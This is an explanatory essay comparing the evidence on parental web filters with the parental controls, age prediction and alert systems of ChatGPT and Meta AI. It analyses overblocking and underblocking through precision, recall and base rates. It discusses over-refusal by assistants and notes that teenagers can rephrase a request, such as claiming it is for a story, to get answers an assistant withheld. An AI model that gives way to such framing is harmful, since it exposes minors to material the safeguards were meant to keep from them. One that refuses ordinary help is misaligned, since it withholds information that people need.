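# What two decades of parental web filtering predict for parental controls on AI assistants

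## How web filters and AI parental controls work

Parental controls are settings that let a parent or guardian manage how a child uses a device, an online service or an AI assistant. The most familiar kind is the web filter, software that blocks web pages. Parents have installed filters on home computers since the 1990s. American schools and public libraries use them partly because a federal law, the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 (CIPA), ties certain subsidies to filtering. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which write an answer to whatever the user types, got parental controls much later. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its first set in September 2025 and has expanded it several times since.

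More than two decades of tests, court records and surveys cover web filters, while ChatGPT's parental controls have been available for little more than a year. How much the older evidence can tell us about the newer controls depends partly on how similarly the two work. Both do much the same job for worried parents, but a filter acts on a page that someone else has already published, usually using a label the filter's vendor assigned in advance, whereas an assistant writes its answer only when the child asks for it.

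### How a filter blocks a page

Vendors guard the workings of their filters as trade secrets, so much of what outsiders know comes from a single trial. Libraries, library users and website publishers sued to stop CIPA from applying to public libraries, and three federal judges heard eight days of evidence in 2002. Presiding judge Becker's opinion, *American Library Association v. United States* (2002), describes how four leading filters worked. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2003 on constitutional grounds that did not affect this description. A lawyer for one vendor, N2H2, attended the trial and objected several times when testimony came close to the company's secrets.

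CIPA requires schools and libraries that take certain federal subsidies, chiefly the E-rate discount on internet access, to certify that they use a "technology protection measure" on their computers. The measure must block obscene images and child pornography for all users, and images that are "harmful to minors" when the user is a minor.

All four filters compared each address a user requested with a control list that the vendor had compiled earlier. The three vendors that gave depositions had lists of between 200,000 and 600,000 addresses. Each address was tagged with one or more categories, such as Gambling, Weapons, Job Search or Swimsuits, and a vendor might have 30 or 40 categories. The administrator (a librarian, a school's IT office or a parent) chose which categories to block. If the address belonged to a blocked category, the user saw a denial screen. Otherwise the page opened,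 even if the vendor had never come across it.

Administrators could add or remove single addresses in their own copy of the list. N2H2 also offered "exception" categories, so that a page tagged both Sex and Education would open even if the administrator had chosen to block the Sex category. Few sites qualified. Of those that N2H2 had tagged Sex in November 2001, 3.6 percent also had the Education tag and 2.9 percent had the Medical tag. Nobody outside the company could read the list, so a librarian who wanted to know what the library was blocking had to test addresses one at a time. Vendors generally did not tell site owners that they had blocked their sites.

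The vendor compiled the list in two steps, which Becker called harvesting and winnowing. Harvesting meant gathering addresses that looked likely to belong in a category. Staff typed keywords into search engines, followed links from directories, bought lists from other firms, read records of newly registered domain names and searched their own customers' logs. Crawling software then followed the links on those pages to find more. Each of these methods missed pages. Search engines had indexed only about half of the pages they could have reached. They also searched only text, so they could miss a page of explicit photographs with no words on it. This was a problem for libraries, which were buying the filters to comply with a law about images.

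Vendors then sorted the harvested pages into categories, a step called winnowing. The crudest method was keyword matching, which misses some explicit pages and blocks some innocent ones, because no string of words appears on every explicit page and most such strings also appear on innocent ones. Vendors also used statistical classifiers. An engineer trains such a program on pages that people have already sorted, and the program works out how much weight to give each word or other feature of the text. It then assigns every new page to a category with some probability. All the vendors that gave depositions also used human review at some point, with staffs of between eight and a few dozen reviewers. One vendor reported that 10,000 to 30,000 pages entered its queue each day. The web was then growing by about 1.5 million pages a day, so even the larger figure equals only 2 percent of the daily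 growth. Newer filters can classify a page's text or pictures as it loads, so they depend less on a list, though lists and categories remain the basic design.

A filter's coverage also depends on where it runs. A filter installed on a child's laptop works wherever the laptop is used but doesn't cover the child's phone. A filter on a school or library network covers every device connected to it, but only while the device is connected. An internet provider can filter a household's whole connection, but a phone using mobile data bypasses that filter.

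### Shortcuts and the errors they cause

Overblocking means blocking or refusing material that a rule was not meant to cover, and underblocking means letting through material that it was meant to cover. Both terms depend on the rule being applied, and a web filter can be judged by at least two, the vendor's category and the law. Becker found that no vendor's category matched CIPA's definitions. For example, blocking a page of written erotica without pictures is correct under a vendor's "sexually explicit" category but is overblocking under CIPA, which covers only images.

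Some errors are misjudgments by a tired reviewer or a weak classifier. But many of the errors in the trial record came from shortcuts that vendors took because they could not review every page.

The most consequential practice was to label whole sites. A reviewer looked at the home page and tagged the site's root address, and the tag applied to every page under it. The vendors that gave depositions all classed the entire Playboy site as adult or pornographic, and so blocked its text interviews with politicians along with its photographs. One section of a site could also determine the label for the rest. N2H2's filter classed every page of Salon.com, a magazine of news and cultural commentary, under "Sex, Profanity" because the site ran a regular column on sexual issues. Where a site required a login or payment, reviewers commonly judged it by what they could see before that point. Encryption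 is now another reason that network filters treat sites as wholes. On an encrypted connection, they can usually detect which site a user has requested but not which page, unless the school has installed its own certificate on the device.

A second shortcut was to block by IP address, the number that identifies a server. Hosting companies put many unrelated sites on one server, and Becker noted that hundreds of thousands of sites could share a single address. A vendor that blocked the address blocked all of them, though it may have looked at only one.

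Caches and translation sites posed a harder problem. A search engine's cache keeps archived copies of pages, and a translation service fetches a page and displays it in another language. In both cases the page appears under the intermediary's address, so it doesn't match the control list. "Anonymizer" sites, which fetch pages to hide who is reading them, have the same effect. Vendors often responded by blocking the intermediary. This overblocked on a large scale, because nearly everything in a search engine's cache is harmless, but leaving the cache open would have given users a route to any page on the web. Vendors labelled whole sites mainly to save labour, but hiring more reviewers would not have solved the problem of intermediaries.

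Finally, most vendors rechecked a page they had labeled only if somebody asked. When a blocked site closed, its IP address could pass to an unrelated owner, whose site was then blocked. A page that a reviewer had passed as harmless could also add explicit pictures later and stay unblocked, but Becker thought that the failure to re-review mainly increased overblocking.

### ChatGPT: who counts as a minor

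An AI assistant has no control list of answers to allow or block. ChatGPT, the most complete example of AI parental controls as of December 2026, starts by labeling the user by age instead. A parent who installs a filter on a laptop knows whose laptop it is, while OpenAI has an account and a birth date that somebody typed in.

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age, from a typed birth date to an identity document. In January 2026 OpenAI began using one such method, age prediction, which estimates age from how a person uses the account. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals used: how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about.

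The prediction can override the birth date. It can also change, so a new estimate may move an adult who has used ordinary ChatGPT for some time into the version for teenagers. When OpenAI is not confident of someone's age, it applies the teenage version. An adult placed there by mistake can verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking firm, with a live selfie, a government document or, in some cases, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate and stops running predictions on that account. OpenAI concedes that age prediction is not perfect but gives no error rate.

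This loosely resembles inheritance, in that one judgment about the account applies to every conversation that follows, much as one look at a home page determined how a filter treated every page below it. The difference is that OpenAI revisits its judgment and emails people who are adversely affected by it, a notice that owners of blocked websites could not expect in 2002.

### ChatGPT: teen mode

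Teen mode is the stricter default behaviour an AI assistant applies to users the company believes are under 18. OpenAI launched its current version, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026. At the time, it faced lawsuits over young people who had died or been harmed, according to ABC13 Houston's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). OpenAI places users in this mode automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if age prediction indicates that they are under 18.

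ChatGPT's "Reduce sensitive content" setting, which a teenager cannot turn off, is supposed to cut down on graphic violence, on viral challenges that encourage risky behaviour, on sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and on material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes the setting as making answers on these topics more cautious, but does not guarantee that every answer will be appropriate. A web filter's block screen shows users that something has been withheld, whereas a teenager may not notice what a cautious answer about dieting leaves out.

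Other rules govern how the assistant converses, and web filters have no equivalent for these. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI commits to an assistant that does not use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The product also reminds teenagers to take breaks and to check images for private details before uploading them. When a teenager seems to be asking it to do their homework, it can steer them to "study mode", which asks guiding questions and works through the problem in steps.

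According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the content safeguards and reminders switch on automatically, without a parent's involvement, for any eligible account that OpenAI classifies as under 18. Parental controls are an optional addition. The safeguards depended more on parents when OpenAI released parental controls in September 2025. Age prediction did not yet exist, and the company recommended linking accounts as the most effective way for parents to get a teenager into the age-appropriate settings.

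### ChatGPT: the linked account

A linked account is a child's account joined to a parent's, so that the parent can change settings and receive alerts. OpenAI introduced linked accounts on 29 September 2025 (*Einführung von Kindersicherungen*, 2025, the German edition of its announcement). Either side can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent. Either of them can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, the parent gets a notice and can no longer change settings or receive alerts.

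The first version let parents set quiet hours, during which ChatGPT would not work, and turn off voice mode, image generation and memory (the assistant's use of details saved from earlier chats). Parents could also stop OpenAI from training its models on the child's conversations. By late November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* listed eleven settings. The newer ones cover study mode and scheduled study hours, a health feature that can connect to a teenager's health data, and two permissions for ChatGPT Work, a part of the product that can run code and visit websites for the user.

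Eight of the eleven settings in ChatGPT's parental controls are on by default, and seven of those permit something. The eighth, "Reduce sensitive content", is a restriction that teen mode already applies. Quiet hours, study hours and automatic study mode are off by default. A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing therefore gains alerts and very little else, and the teenager's conversations remain available for training. The administrator of a web filter also has to make choices, but chooses categories of subject matter, while most of ChatGPT's parental settings control features and hours. The one content setting can only loosen what teen mode already does, and OpenAI keeps other teen protections in place even when a parent turns it off.

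The switches also do less than a parent might expect from their names. Turning off the health feature disconnects it and deletes its synced data, but the teenager can still ask ChatGPT about health. Turning off the built-in browser in ChatGPT Work does not turn off web search. Some changes apply only to new conversations, so existing chats keep the old settings.

Linking accounts does not let parents see the teenager's conversations, chat history, live activity or connected health data. OpenAI tells parents that its support staff cannot provide the transcript, even after an alert about a possible suicide risk.

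### ChatGPT: parent alerts

A parent alert is a message sent to a parent when a child's conversation or browsing is judged dangerous. ChatGPT sends alerts only to parents with a linked account. In the original September 2025 design, software looked for signs that a teenager might be thinking of self-harm, and a small, trained team reviewed what it found. If the team saw acute distress, OpenAI contacted the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The company said it would accept some false alarms rather than stay silent.

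OpenAI has since expanded the triggers for alerts. Since 13 July 2026, it has also alerted parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. It does not intend these alerts to cover fiction, gaming, talk about news or politics, general anger or abstract questions, but these distinctions are hard to draw from the text of a chat. In August, it added alerts about eating disorders. In late November, it was still gradually rolling out its newest alerts, which notify parents when ChatGPT has ended a conversation or temporarily suspended an account over a serious concern about violence.

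Trained reviewers check self-harm and eating-disorder cases before an alert goes out, while cases about violence may follow another process. The parent receives a short alert with the type of concern, any action on the account, and sources of help. Parents might not expect some of the gaps in coverage. For example, eating-disorder alerts come only from ordinary chats, not from ChatGPT Work or from Codex, the coding tool. OpenAI warns that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss things. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, discussed suicidal thoughts on newly linked accounts and received no alerts.

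### Meta AI and other assistants

Since April 2026, Meta has let parents who supervise a teenager's account see the topics the teenager raised with its assistant, Meta AI, over the past seven days, but not the messages. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, reported that on 5 October the company extended this to the assistant's own app, and MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) described the extension as global. A topic appears even when Meta AI declined to answer, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), so the list somewhat resembles a filter's log of blocked requests.

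The log shows parents only broad topics, however. Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* gives the example of a teenager who asks how to comfort a friend whose siblings often ignore him, which the parent sees as "Relationships". "Health and Well-being" covers physical health, emotional health and substance use, so a parent who sees that topic cannot tell which of them came up. At most ten topics appear at a time, and the teenager can see them too.

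Meta's content rules have tightened over the same period. In 2025, Meta still let teenagers use a limited group of AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities (*Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, 2025). According to its 2026 help page, no one under 18 can use them. Teenagers start on a setting modelled on film ratings for ages 13 and up, and a supervising parent can choose a stricter one called Limited Content.

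Meta added alerts about suicide and self-harm on 16 July 2026, starting in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, according to Good Morning America's *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). An AI system flags the conversation and a person reviews it before Meta alerts the parent. Good Morning America reported that Meta, like OpenAI, leans towards sending the alert when the teenager's intent is unclear. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) also describes changes to the assistant so that it acknowledges a teenager's feelings and does not end the exchange too abruptly when it points to sources of help. At the end of October, Meta brought alerts to Facebook, where they also cover repeated searches for self-harm material, as Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly'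 search for self-harm content*. Parents using Meta's tools therefore get some information every week, while parents using ChatGPT's are notified only if OpenAI finds a serious concern.

Other companies had adopted quite different rules by the end of 2025. Google had begun to open its Gemini assistant to children under 13 through Family Link, the service parents use to manage a young child's Google account, and parents could switch Gemini off there. Character.AI, a service built around chats with invented personas, barred under-18s from open-ended conversation that November. Anthropic's terms restricted its assistant, Claude, to adults, so parents had no teen mode to configure and the company relied entirely on keeping minors out.

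The table matches each part of a web filter with its closest equivalent in an AI assistant. Some matches are loose, especially the first.

| Web filter | AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Control list of labelled addresses | Teen mode, which shapes each answer as the model writes it |
| Installation on a child's device or a school network, which settles who is filtered | Stated age, age prediction or an age check |
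| Categories that an administrator switches on or off | Settings on a linked account, mostly for features and hours |
| Denial screen | A refusal, a more cautious answer or a pointer to sources of help |
| Log of blocked requests | Parent alerts and, at Meta, a weekly list of topics |
| Unblocking request for a page | Age check for an adult placed in teen mode by mistake |

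## Why filters make errors, and what changes when the filter is a language model

The vendors in the 2002 trial could have avoided some of their mistakes with more reviewers, such as labelling a whole magazine by one of its columns. Other mistakes come from sorting a very large number of things with an imperfect test. The arithmetic is the same whether the software is blocking web pages, estimating a ChatGPT user's age or looking for signs of suicidal thinking in a chat. An assistant that writes its own answers can avoid several of a web filter's errors, but this arithmetic still applies to it.

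### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a filter sorts content. Precision is the share of blocked items that the filter should have blocked. Recall is the share of items the filter should have blocked that it did block.

precision = rightly blocked items ÷ all blocked items

recall = rightly blocked items ÷ all items that should be blocked

Becker explained precision and recall with an example from Geoffrey Nunberg, an expert witness for the plaintiffs. A program has to find the dogs in a database of 1,000 animal pictures, 200 of which show dogs. It returns 100 pictures, 80 of dogs and 20 of other animals. Its precision is 80 percent, because 80 of the 100 pictures it returned show dogs. Its recall is 40 percent, because it found 80 of the 200 dog pictures. A filter with the same scores would be wrong about a fifth of what it blocked and would let through 60 percent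 of what it was meant to stop.

The program could find every dog by returning every picture of a four-legged animal. Recall would rise to 100 percent, but the results would also include cats and horses. If 700 of the pictures showed four-legged animals, precision would fall to 29 percent. Similarly, a filter that blocks every page containing "sex" misses fewer explicit pages than one that looks for the phrase "free pictures of people having sex", but it also blocks many more innocent ones. Loosening a rule can never lower recall, because the filter still catches everything it caught before. It usually lowers precision, because a strict rule catches the clearest cases and each loosening adds more doubtful ones.

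Human reviewers face the same choice. If they block only the pages they have read, they miss most of the web. If they block whole sites or servers, they catch more but also overblock more. Becker pointed out that a filter could avoid all overblocking by blocking only one explicit site, or avoid all underblocking by allowing only the Sesame Street site. But he concluded that any filter reasonably effective against sexually explicit material would necessarily block a substantial amount of other material.

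That finding was about the technology of 2002. A better classifier can improve both precision and recall, and classifiers have improved a great deal since then. But even with a better classifier, someone still has to decide how strict to make it. The technology blog Educated Guesswork gives the example of a home pregnancy test, which measures a hormone. The hormone's level varies continuously, so the maker has to pick the level that counts as pregnant. Makers aim to give a false positive to no more than 5 percent of women who are not pregnant, and accept whatever rate of missed pregnancies results.

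### How one filter can miss 20 percent or 0.2 percent

Error rates are easy to misread because the same mistakes can produce a high or low rate, depending on the denominator. In a footnote, Becker imagined a sample of 1,010 sites from a library's log, 10 of them pornographic. The filter misses 2 of the 10 and wrongly blocks nothing. The standard method divides the 2 misses by the 10 sites the filter should have blocked, which gives an underblocking rate of 20 percent. One of the government's experts had instead divided misses by all the sites the filter left open. In this example, that means dividing 2 by 1,002, which gives a rate of 0.2 percent.

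Both calculations are correct. The filter let through 20 percent of pornographic sites, but only 0.2 percent of the sites it left open were pornographic. The second figure is low mainly because the library's users seldom visited such sites. Even with no filter, it would have been only 1 percent.

Overblocking can also be calculated with two different denominators. The share of blocked sites that were harmless is 100 percent minus precision, and the share of harmless sites that the filter blocked is the false positive rate.

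false positive rate = wrongly blocked items ÷ all items that should not be blocked

Suppose the filter in Becker's example had also blocked 5 of the 1,000 innocent sites. Its false positive rate would be only 0.5 percent, but 5 of the 13 sites it blocked, or 38 percent, would be mistakes.

### Why most alerts about a rare danger are false

The gap between those two figures grows as the target becomes rarer. Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the target has a low base rate, meaning that it makes up a small share of everything tested.

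Take an illustrative case with invented numbers. Teenagers have 10,000 conversations with an assistant, and 10 of these involve an acute risk of self-harm. A detector has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate. It flags 9 of the 10 dangerous conversations and misses one. It also flags 1 percent of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is about 100. If every flag became a parent alert, 109 parents would get one and only 9 of the alerts would be right, a precision of 8 percent. The general formula is:

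precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Improving the detector's recall barely helps. Even with perfect recall, only 10 of 110 alerts would be correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent. A higher base rate would help far more than better recall. If 100 of the 10,000 conversations were dangerous, almost half of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

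This affects how to read test results, because developers often test a detector on a set with many dangerous examples. Otherwise they would have too few to learn anything from. If half the examples were dangerous, this detector's precision would be 99 percent. A company could truthfully report that figure even though eleven out of twelve alerts to parents would be false.

OpenAI and Meta have people check many flagged conversations before anyone contacts a parent, which can greatly reduce false alerts. Suppose reviewers approve 8 of the 9 true flags and reject 95 of the 100 false ones. Parents then receive 13 alerts, 8 of them correct. But the reviewers have wrongly rejected one real case, and they never see the one the software missed. The detector would also send them nearly 11,000 of every million conversations to read. Raising the flagging threshold would reduce that load but also lower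 recall.

We don't know how often ChatGPT's alerts miss a teenager in danger. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reported that the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for as long as an hour and received no alerts. That is worrying, but a handful of conversations on new accounts isn't enough to estimate a miss rate or to tell whether the software or the reviewers were at fault.

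For a parent concerned with one child over many months, the type of error also matters. Educated Guesswork distinguishes random errors from deterministic ones, which tend to recur in the same circumstances. If a detector flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations at random, a teenager who had 100 of them would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false flag. In practice, false flags probably cluster among certain teenagers. One who writes horror stories might be flagged every week, while most teenagers never would be. Missed cases can cluster too, so a teenager who describes distress in slang the detector doesn't recognise might go unnoticed however often it comes up.

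### Who ends up in teen mode

Minors make up a much larger share of ChatGPT's users than suicidal crises do of conversations, so base rates distort age prediction less than crisis detection, but they still matter. In a second illustrative case, minors hold 10 percent of a service's 1,000,000 accounts, and its age prediction has 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate. The service puts 90,000 minors in teen mode and leaves 10,000 in the adult version. It also puts 45,000 of the 900,000 adults in teen mode, so adults hold a third of the 135,000 accounts there.

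Mistakes are likely because the clues to a user's age are indirect. Those Meta uses on Instagram include birthday posts, the user's friends and the times of day the user logs in (Ortutay, 2026, *Amid legal battles, social media companies are trying harder*). Someone who is offline during school hours is probably of school age, but could be a teacher.

OpenAI has published no error rate, but the Wall Street Journal reported that the system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time, according to Engadget's summary, *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. The figure dates from early 2026 or before, so the current rate may differ.

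A 12 percent miss rate means 88 percent recall. No one has reported the share of adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for minors, so the table uses three assumed values.

| Share of minors caught | Share of adults taken for minors | Minors outside teen mode | Adults in teen mode | Adults' share of teen mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (invented) | 5% (invented) | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| 88% (reported) | 1% (assumed) | 12,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
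| 88% (reported) | 5% (assumed) | 12,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
| 88% (reported) | 10% (assumed) | 12,000 | 90,000 | 51% |

The reported rate is close to the invented one, so using it hardly changes the result. The result depends much more on the missing rate, which could mean that adults make up anywhere from a tenth to half of the users in teen mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were placed in teen mode, some of whom thought that proving their age would invade their privacy. These complaints are evidence that the error happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

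The number of teenagers placed in the adult version depends on which group the 12 percent figure covers. Engadget put the number of teenagers using ChatGPT at around 100 million a week, and 12 percent of them would be 12 million. But teenagers who give their true age go into teen mode regardless of the prediction. If the figure covers only minors who entered an adult's birth date, the number in the adult version is 12 percent of that smaller group.

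Meta hasn't published error rates for its AI age checks either (eWeek, *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data*). But it accepted limits on such errors in August 2026, when it settled claims by state attorneys general that Facebook and Instagram had harmed children. According to *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* (Greene, 2026), Meta may misclassify no more than 3 percent of users aged 13 to 15 as adults, and no more than 10 percent of those aged 16 and 17. These limits apply to social media platforms, and Meta's actual error rates may be higher or lower. If the 100,000 minors in the example were spread evenly over the ages from 13 to 17, a system with error rates exactly at both limits would leave 5,800 of them outside teen mode.

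The looser ceiling for older teenagers makes sense because most errors fall near the threshold. Roblox, a gaming platform, says its face scans can estimate the ages of people from about 5 to 25 to within a year or two. An error that small could still classify a 17-year-old as an adult.

Two companies with equally good systems could report different error rates, so anyone comparing such figures has to check what they count. In the examples above, a false positive is an adult taken for a minor. The settlement and Persona, the firm that checks ages for ChatGPT, use the term for a minor taken for an adult. The rules also differ on which failures to include. According to *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the settlement leaves out cases in which a user tricks the age check, while New York's rules count inconclusive checks as false positives.

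A Utah law, which a court has put on hold, would instead require 95 percent overall accuracy. The system in the first row of the table classifies 94.5 percent of accounts correctly and would fail, while a system that found only half of the minors would pass if it never mistook an adult for a minor.

### What defaulting to teen mode does

OpenAI applies teen mode when it is unsure of a user's age. This is a looser rule in the sense used above, so it leaves fewer minors in the adult version but puts more adults in teen mode.

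How sure a company should be that a user is a minor before using teen mode depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose a company believes that leaving a minor in the adult version does nine times as much harm as putting an adult in teen mode. It should then use teen mode whenever it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the user is a minor. If minors hold 10 percent of accounts, a new account about which the company knows nothing else has exactly a 10 percent chance of belonging to a minor. If the company thought the first error was more than nine times as harmful, it would have to start every such account in teen mode. OpenAI hasn't said what threshold it uses.

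Suppose the cautious default raises the share of minors identified from 90 to 97 percent and the share of adults mistaken for minors from 5 to 15 percent. In the example, the number of minors in the adult version falls from 10,000 to 3,000. The number of adults in teen mode rises from 45,000 to 135,000, which is more than the number of minors there. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much teen mode inconveniences adults. A more cautious answer about violence in a novel may not bother them much, but adults who want the full version may have to send a stranger a selfie or a copy of their passport.

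An adult misclassified as a minor can correct the mistake by verifying their age, but a 15-year-old in the adult version has little reason to report it. Similarly, people who can't open a harmless page because of a web filter may complain to the librarian, but few children complain that an explicit page opened. Users' corrections therefore reduce overblocking much more than underblocking.

Age prediction also labels an account rather than a person. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found that 54 percent of Australian 8- to 12-year-olds on social media were using a parent's or carer's account, according to eWeek. If a family shares one ChatGPT account, neither version is right for everyone who uses it.

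The conversation can also provide evidence of a user's age. In December 2025 and January 2026, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, 2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity to guess a user's age from test messages. They wrote some messages in the style of children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling mistakes to match, and others typical of teenagers and adults. When a message stated the child's age or school grade, the chatbots were right 93 to 99 percent of the time. When it gave only indirect clues, such as a favourite cartoon, accuracy started at 19 percent and rose to 42 percent as the chat went on.

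None of the five chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child, although all five companies' policies bar children under 13 (Google makes an exception for accounts that a parent supervises). The messages were invented, and the chatbots' guesses are separate from the system that OpenAI uses to place accounts. But the result matters for any detector, because high recall doesn't protect children unless the company acts on what the detector finds.

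### What an assistant can do that a page filter cannot

A web filter applies the same label to a site whatever the child wants from it. An assistant can take account of the question's wording, the earlier conversation and the apparent purpose. One witness at the 2002 trial had used the internet to research breast cancer and reconstructive surgery for his mother. A filter might block a page on that subject because of its words, its pictures or the other pages on the site. An assistant can answer questions about the surgery and still decline to write erotica.

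Using a language model as the filter could remove the errors that vendors' shortcuts caused. An assistant's answer doesn't inherit a label from a website, and it has no shared server address that could be blocked by mistake. Its label can't be out of date either, because the assistant has just written the answer. The gain is smaller when an assistant searches the web for a teenager, because the links it returns lead to pages that someone else wrote and may later change.

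An assistant can also do more than allow or block a request. It can answer part of a question, explain why it is leaving something out, or suggest a person to talk to. A false positive may therefore do less harm. A teenager learns nothing from a blocked page, but may still learn most of what they needed from an overcautious answer about contraception.

*CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats a flat refusal as a safety failure in itself, because it can cut off a teenager who is asking for help. The prototype first assigns the teenager's message to one of five risk areas, such as self-harm or substance use. A language model drafts a reply, and the software checks it for unsafe content and refusals. If it finds either, it rewrites the draft using rules for that risk area, which specify what to remove and what guidance to add. Acceptable drafts go through unchanged. In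 tests, this substantially reduced both unsafe answers and refusals.

But the prototype still depends on a classifier. The version that An and colleagues chose assigned messages to the right area about 85 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for an older method based on word frequencies. Roughly one message in seven would go to the wrong area, and if its reply needed rewriting, the prototype would apply the wrong rules. A teenager who had mentioned self-harm could get advice meant for one curious about alcohol.

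Partial answers are also harder to measure. Precision and recall require each item to be either blocked or not. A filter's log records every block, so a researcher can check which ones were mistakes. With an assistant, someone has to read the answer and judge whether it left out too much, and two careful readers may disagree.

### Risks that build up over a conversation

Web filters control which pages a child sees, but some of an assistant's risks come from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the company's plan to let adults use ChatGPT for erotica, partly because users might become emotionally dependent on it. Employees also worried about compulsive use and about chats displacing real relationships, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. These warnings concerned a product for adults, but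 An and colleagues cite research suggesting that minors are especially prone to trust AI systems too much and to rely on them emotionally.

A detector that looks at one message at a time may find nothing wrong in such a relationship. It may also miss bad advice that builds up over a series of answers about calories, where each answer might be sensible but together they help a teenager with an eating disorder eat less and less. To catch either problem, the company has to look at weeks of conversation and decide how much attachment or dieting is too much. There is no agreed definition to measure recall against, and no reliable base rate. CR4T works on one reply at a time.

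A language model can also give different answers to the same question, whereas a web filter that blocks a page today will normally block it again in five minutes. Suppose the model withholds a harmful answer 95 percent of the time and each attempt is independent. A teenager who tries ten times then has a 40 percent chance of getting the answer at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, but the teenager can improve the odds by changing the question, for example by saying that it is for a story. An assistant that uses context can answer innocent questions that a crude block would stop, but it also depends on what users say about their purpose, while a web filter checks a page that stays the same whatever the reader claims.

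### Errors that better models will not remove

More capable models should make fewer clear misjudgments, which would reduce both kinds of error at any given level of strictness. People will still have to choose the threshold, based on how much harm they think each kind of error does. Because few conversations involve a suicidal crisis, false alerts will continue to outnumber true ones unless the false positive rate becomes extremely low.

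Vague categories cause a different problem. ChatGPT's teen mode is meant to reduce content that promotes "extreme beauty standards", and reasonable parents could disagree about whether that includes a bodybuilder's training plan. Until someone decides, a classifier has no right answer to find, and its precision and recall depend on who labels the test examples. A better model may apply the company's interpretation more consistently, but that helps only the parents who share it. Greene makes a similar objection to the restrictions on "age inappropriate content" in Meta's settlement, and argues that Meta has had trouble applying these categories.

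The same issue arose in 2002, when a block could be correct under a vendor's category and wrong under the law. OpenAI has begun to publish tests of how its models handle sensitive requests from under-18s, in areas such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence. The cases are deliberately challenging, and OpenAI grades the answers against its own standards for teenagers. A good score would therefore show that the model follows OpenAI's rules in hard cases, but not how often it withholds something harmless in an ordinary conversation, or whether a particular parent would have made the same decisions.

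## Controlled tests of filters and of teen modes

To measure how often a control blocks harmless material, researchers first have to decide what is harmless. In a controlled test, they collect pages or questions, sort them by whether a child should be able to see them, and record what the software does with each. Heins, Cho and Feldman (2006), in *Internet Filters*, counted more than 70 studies of web filters by the autumn of 2001, though some were little more than lists of wrongly blocked sites. Tests of AI parental controls began only in late 2025, and few of them measure both overblocking and underblocking.

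### The 2002 study of health searches

The most useful test of filters is *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, by Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2002. It measured how often the same products wrongly blocked health information and how often they failed to block pornography, at several levels of strictness. Most of the team worked at the University of Michigan, and the Kaiser Family Foundation, which studies health policy, commissioned the research.

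According to the health website EmpowHER, the team first watched 12 teenagers carry out 69 health searches, then imitated those searches on a larger scale. They chose 24 health terms, six from each of four groups: topics unrelated to sex, such as diabetes; sexual parts of the body, such as breast cancer; sexual health, such as preventing pregnancy; and controversial subjects, such as abortion. They added six terms meant to find pornography. They entered all 30 into six search engines popular with teenagers and collected 3,987 pages. Two raters classed 2,467 of these as health information, 516 as pornography and 1,004 as neither. To count as pornography, a page had to show genitals or a sexual act, seem designed to arouse, and have no apparent educational or scientific purpose.

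The team then tried to open the pages through six filters common in schools and libraries, and through AOL's Parental Controls for the home. They tested the school filters at three levels. The loosest blocked only pornography. The intermediate level added categories such as nudity, illegal drugs and weapons. The strictest blocked every category a school might choose, which left little open besides news, health, education, finance, search engines and job listings.

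The table gives the average results. The figures for the three sexual search terms come partly from PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002) and HealthDay's *Net Filters Block Some Health Topics* (2002).

| Setting | Health pages blocked | Harmless results blocked for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay" | Pornographic pages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1.4% | about 10% | 87% |
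| Intermediate | 5% | 20–27% | 90% |
| Strictest | 24% | 50–60% | 91% |

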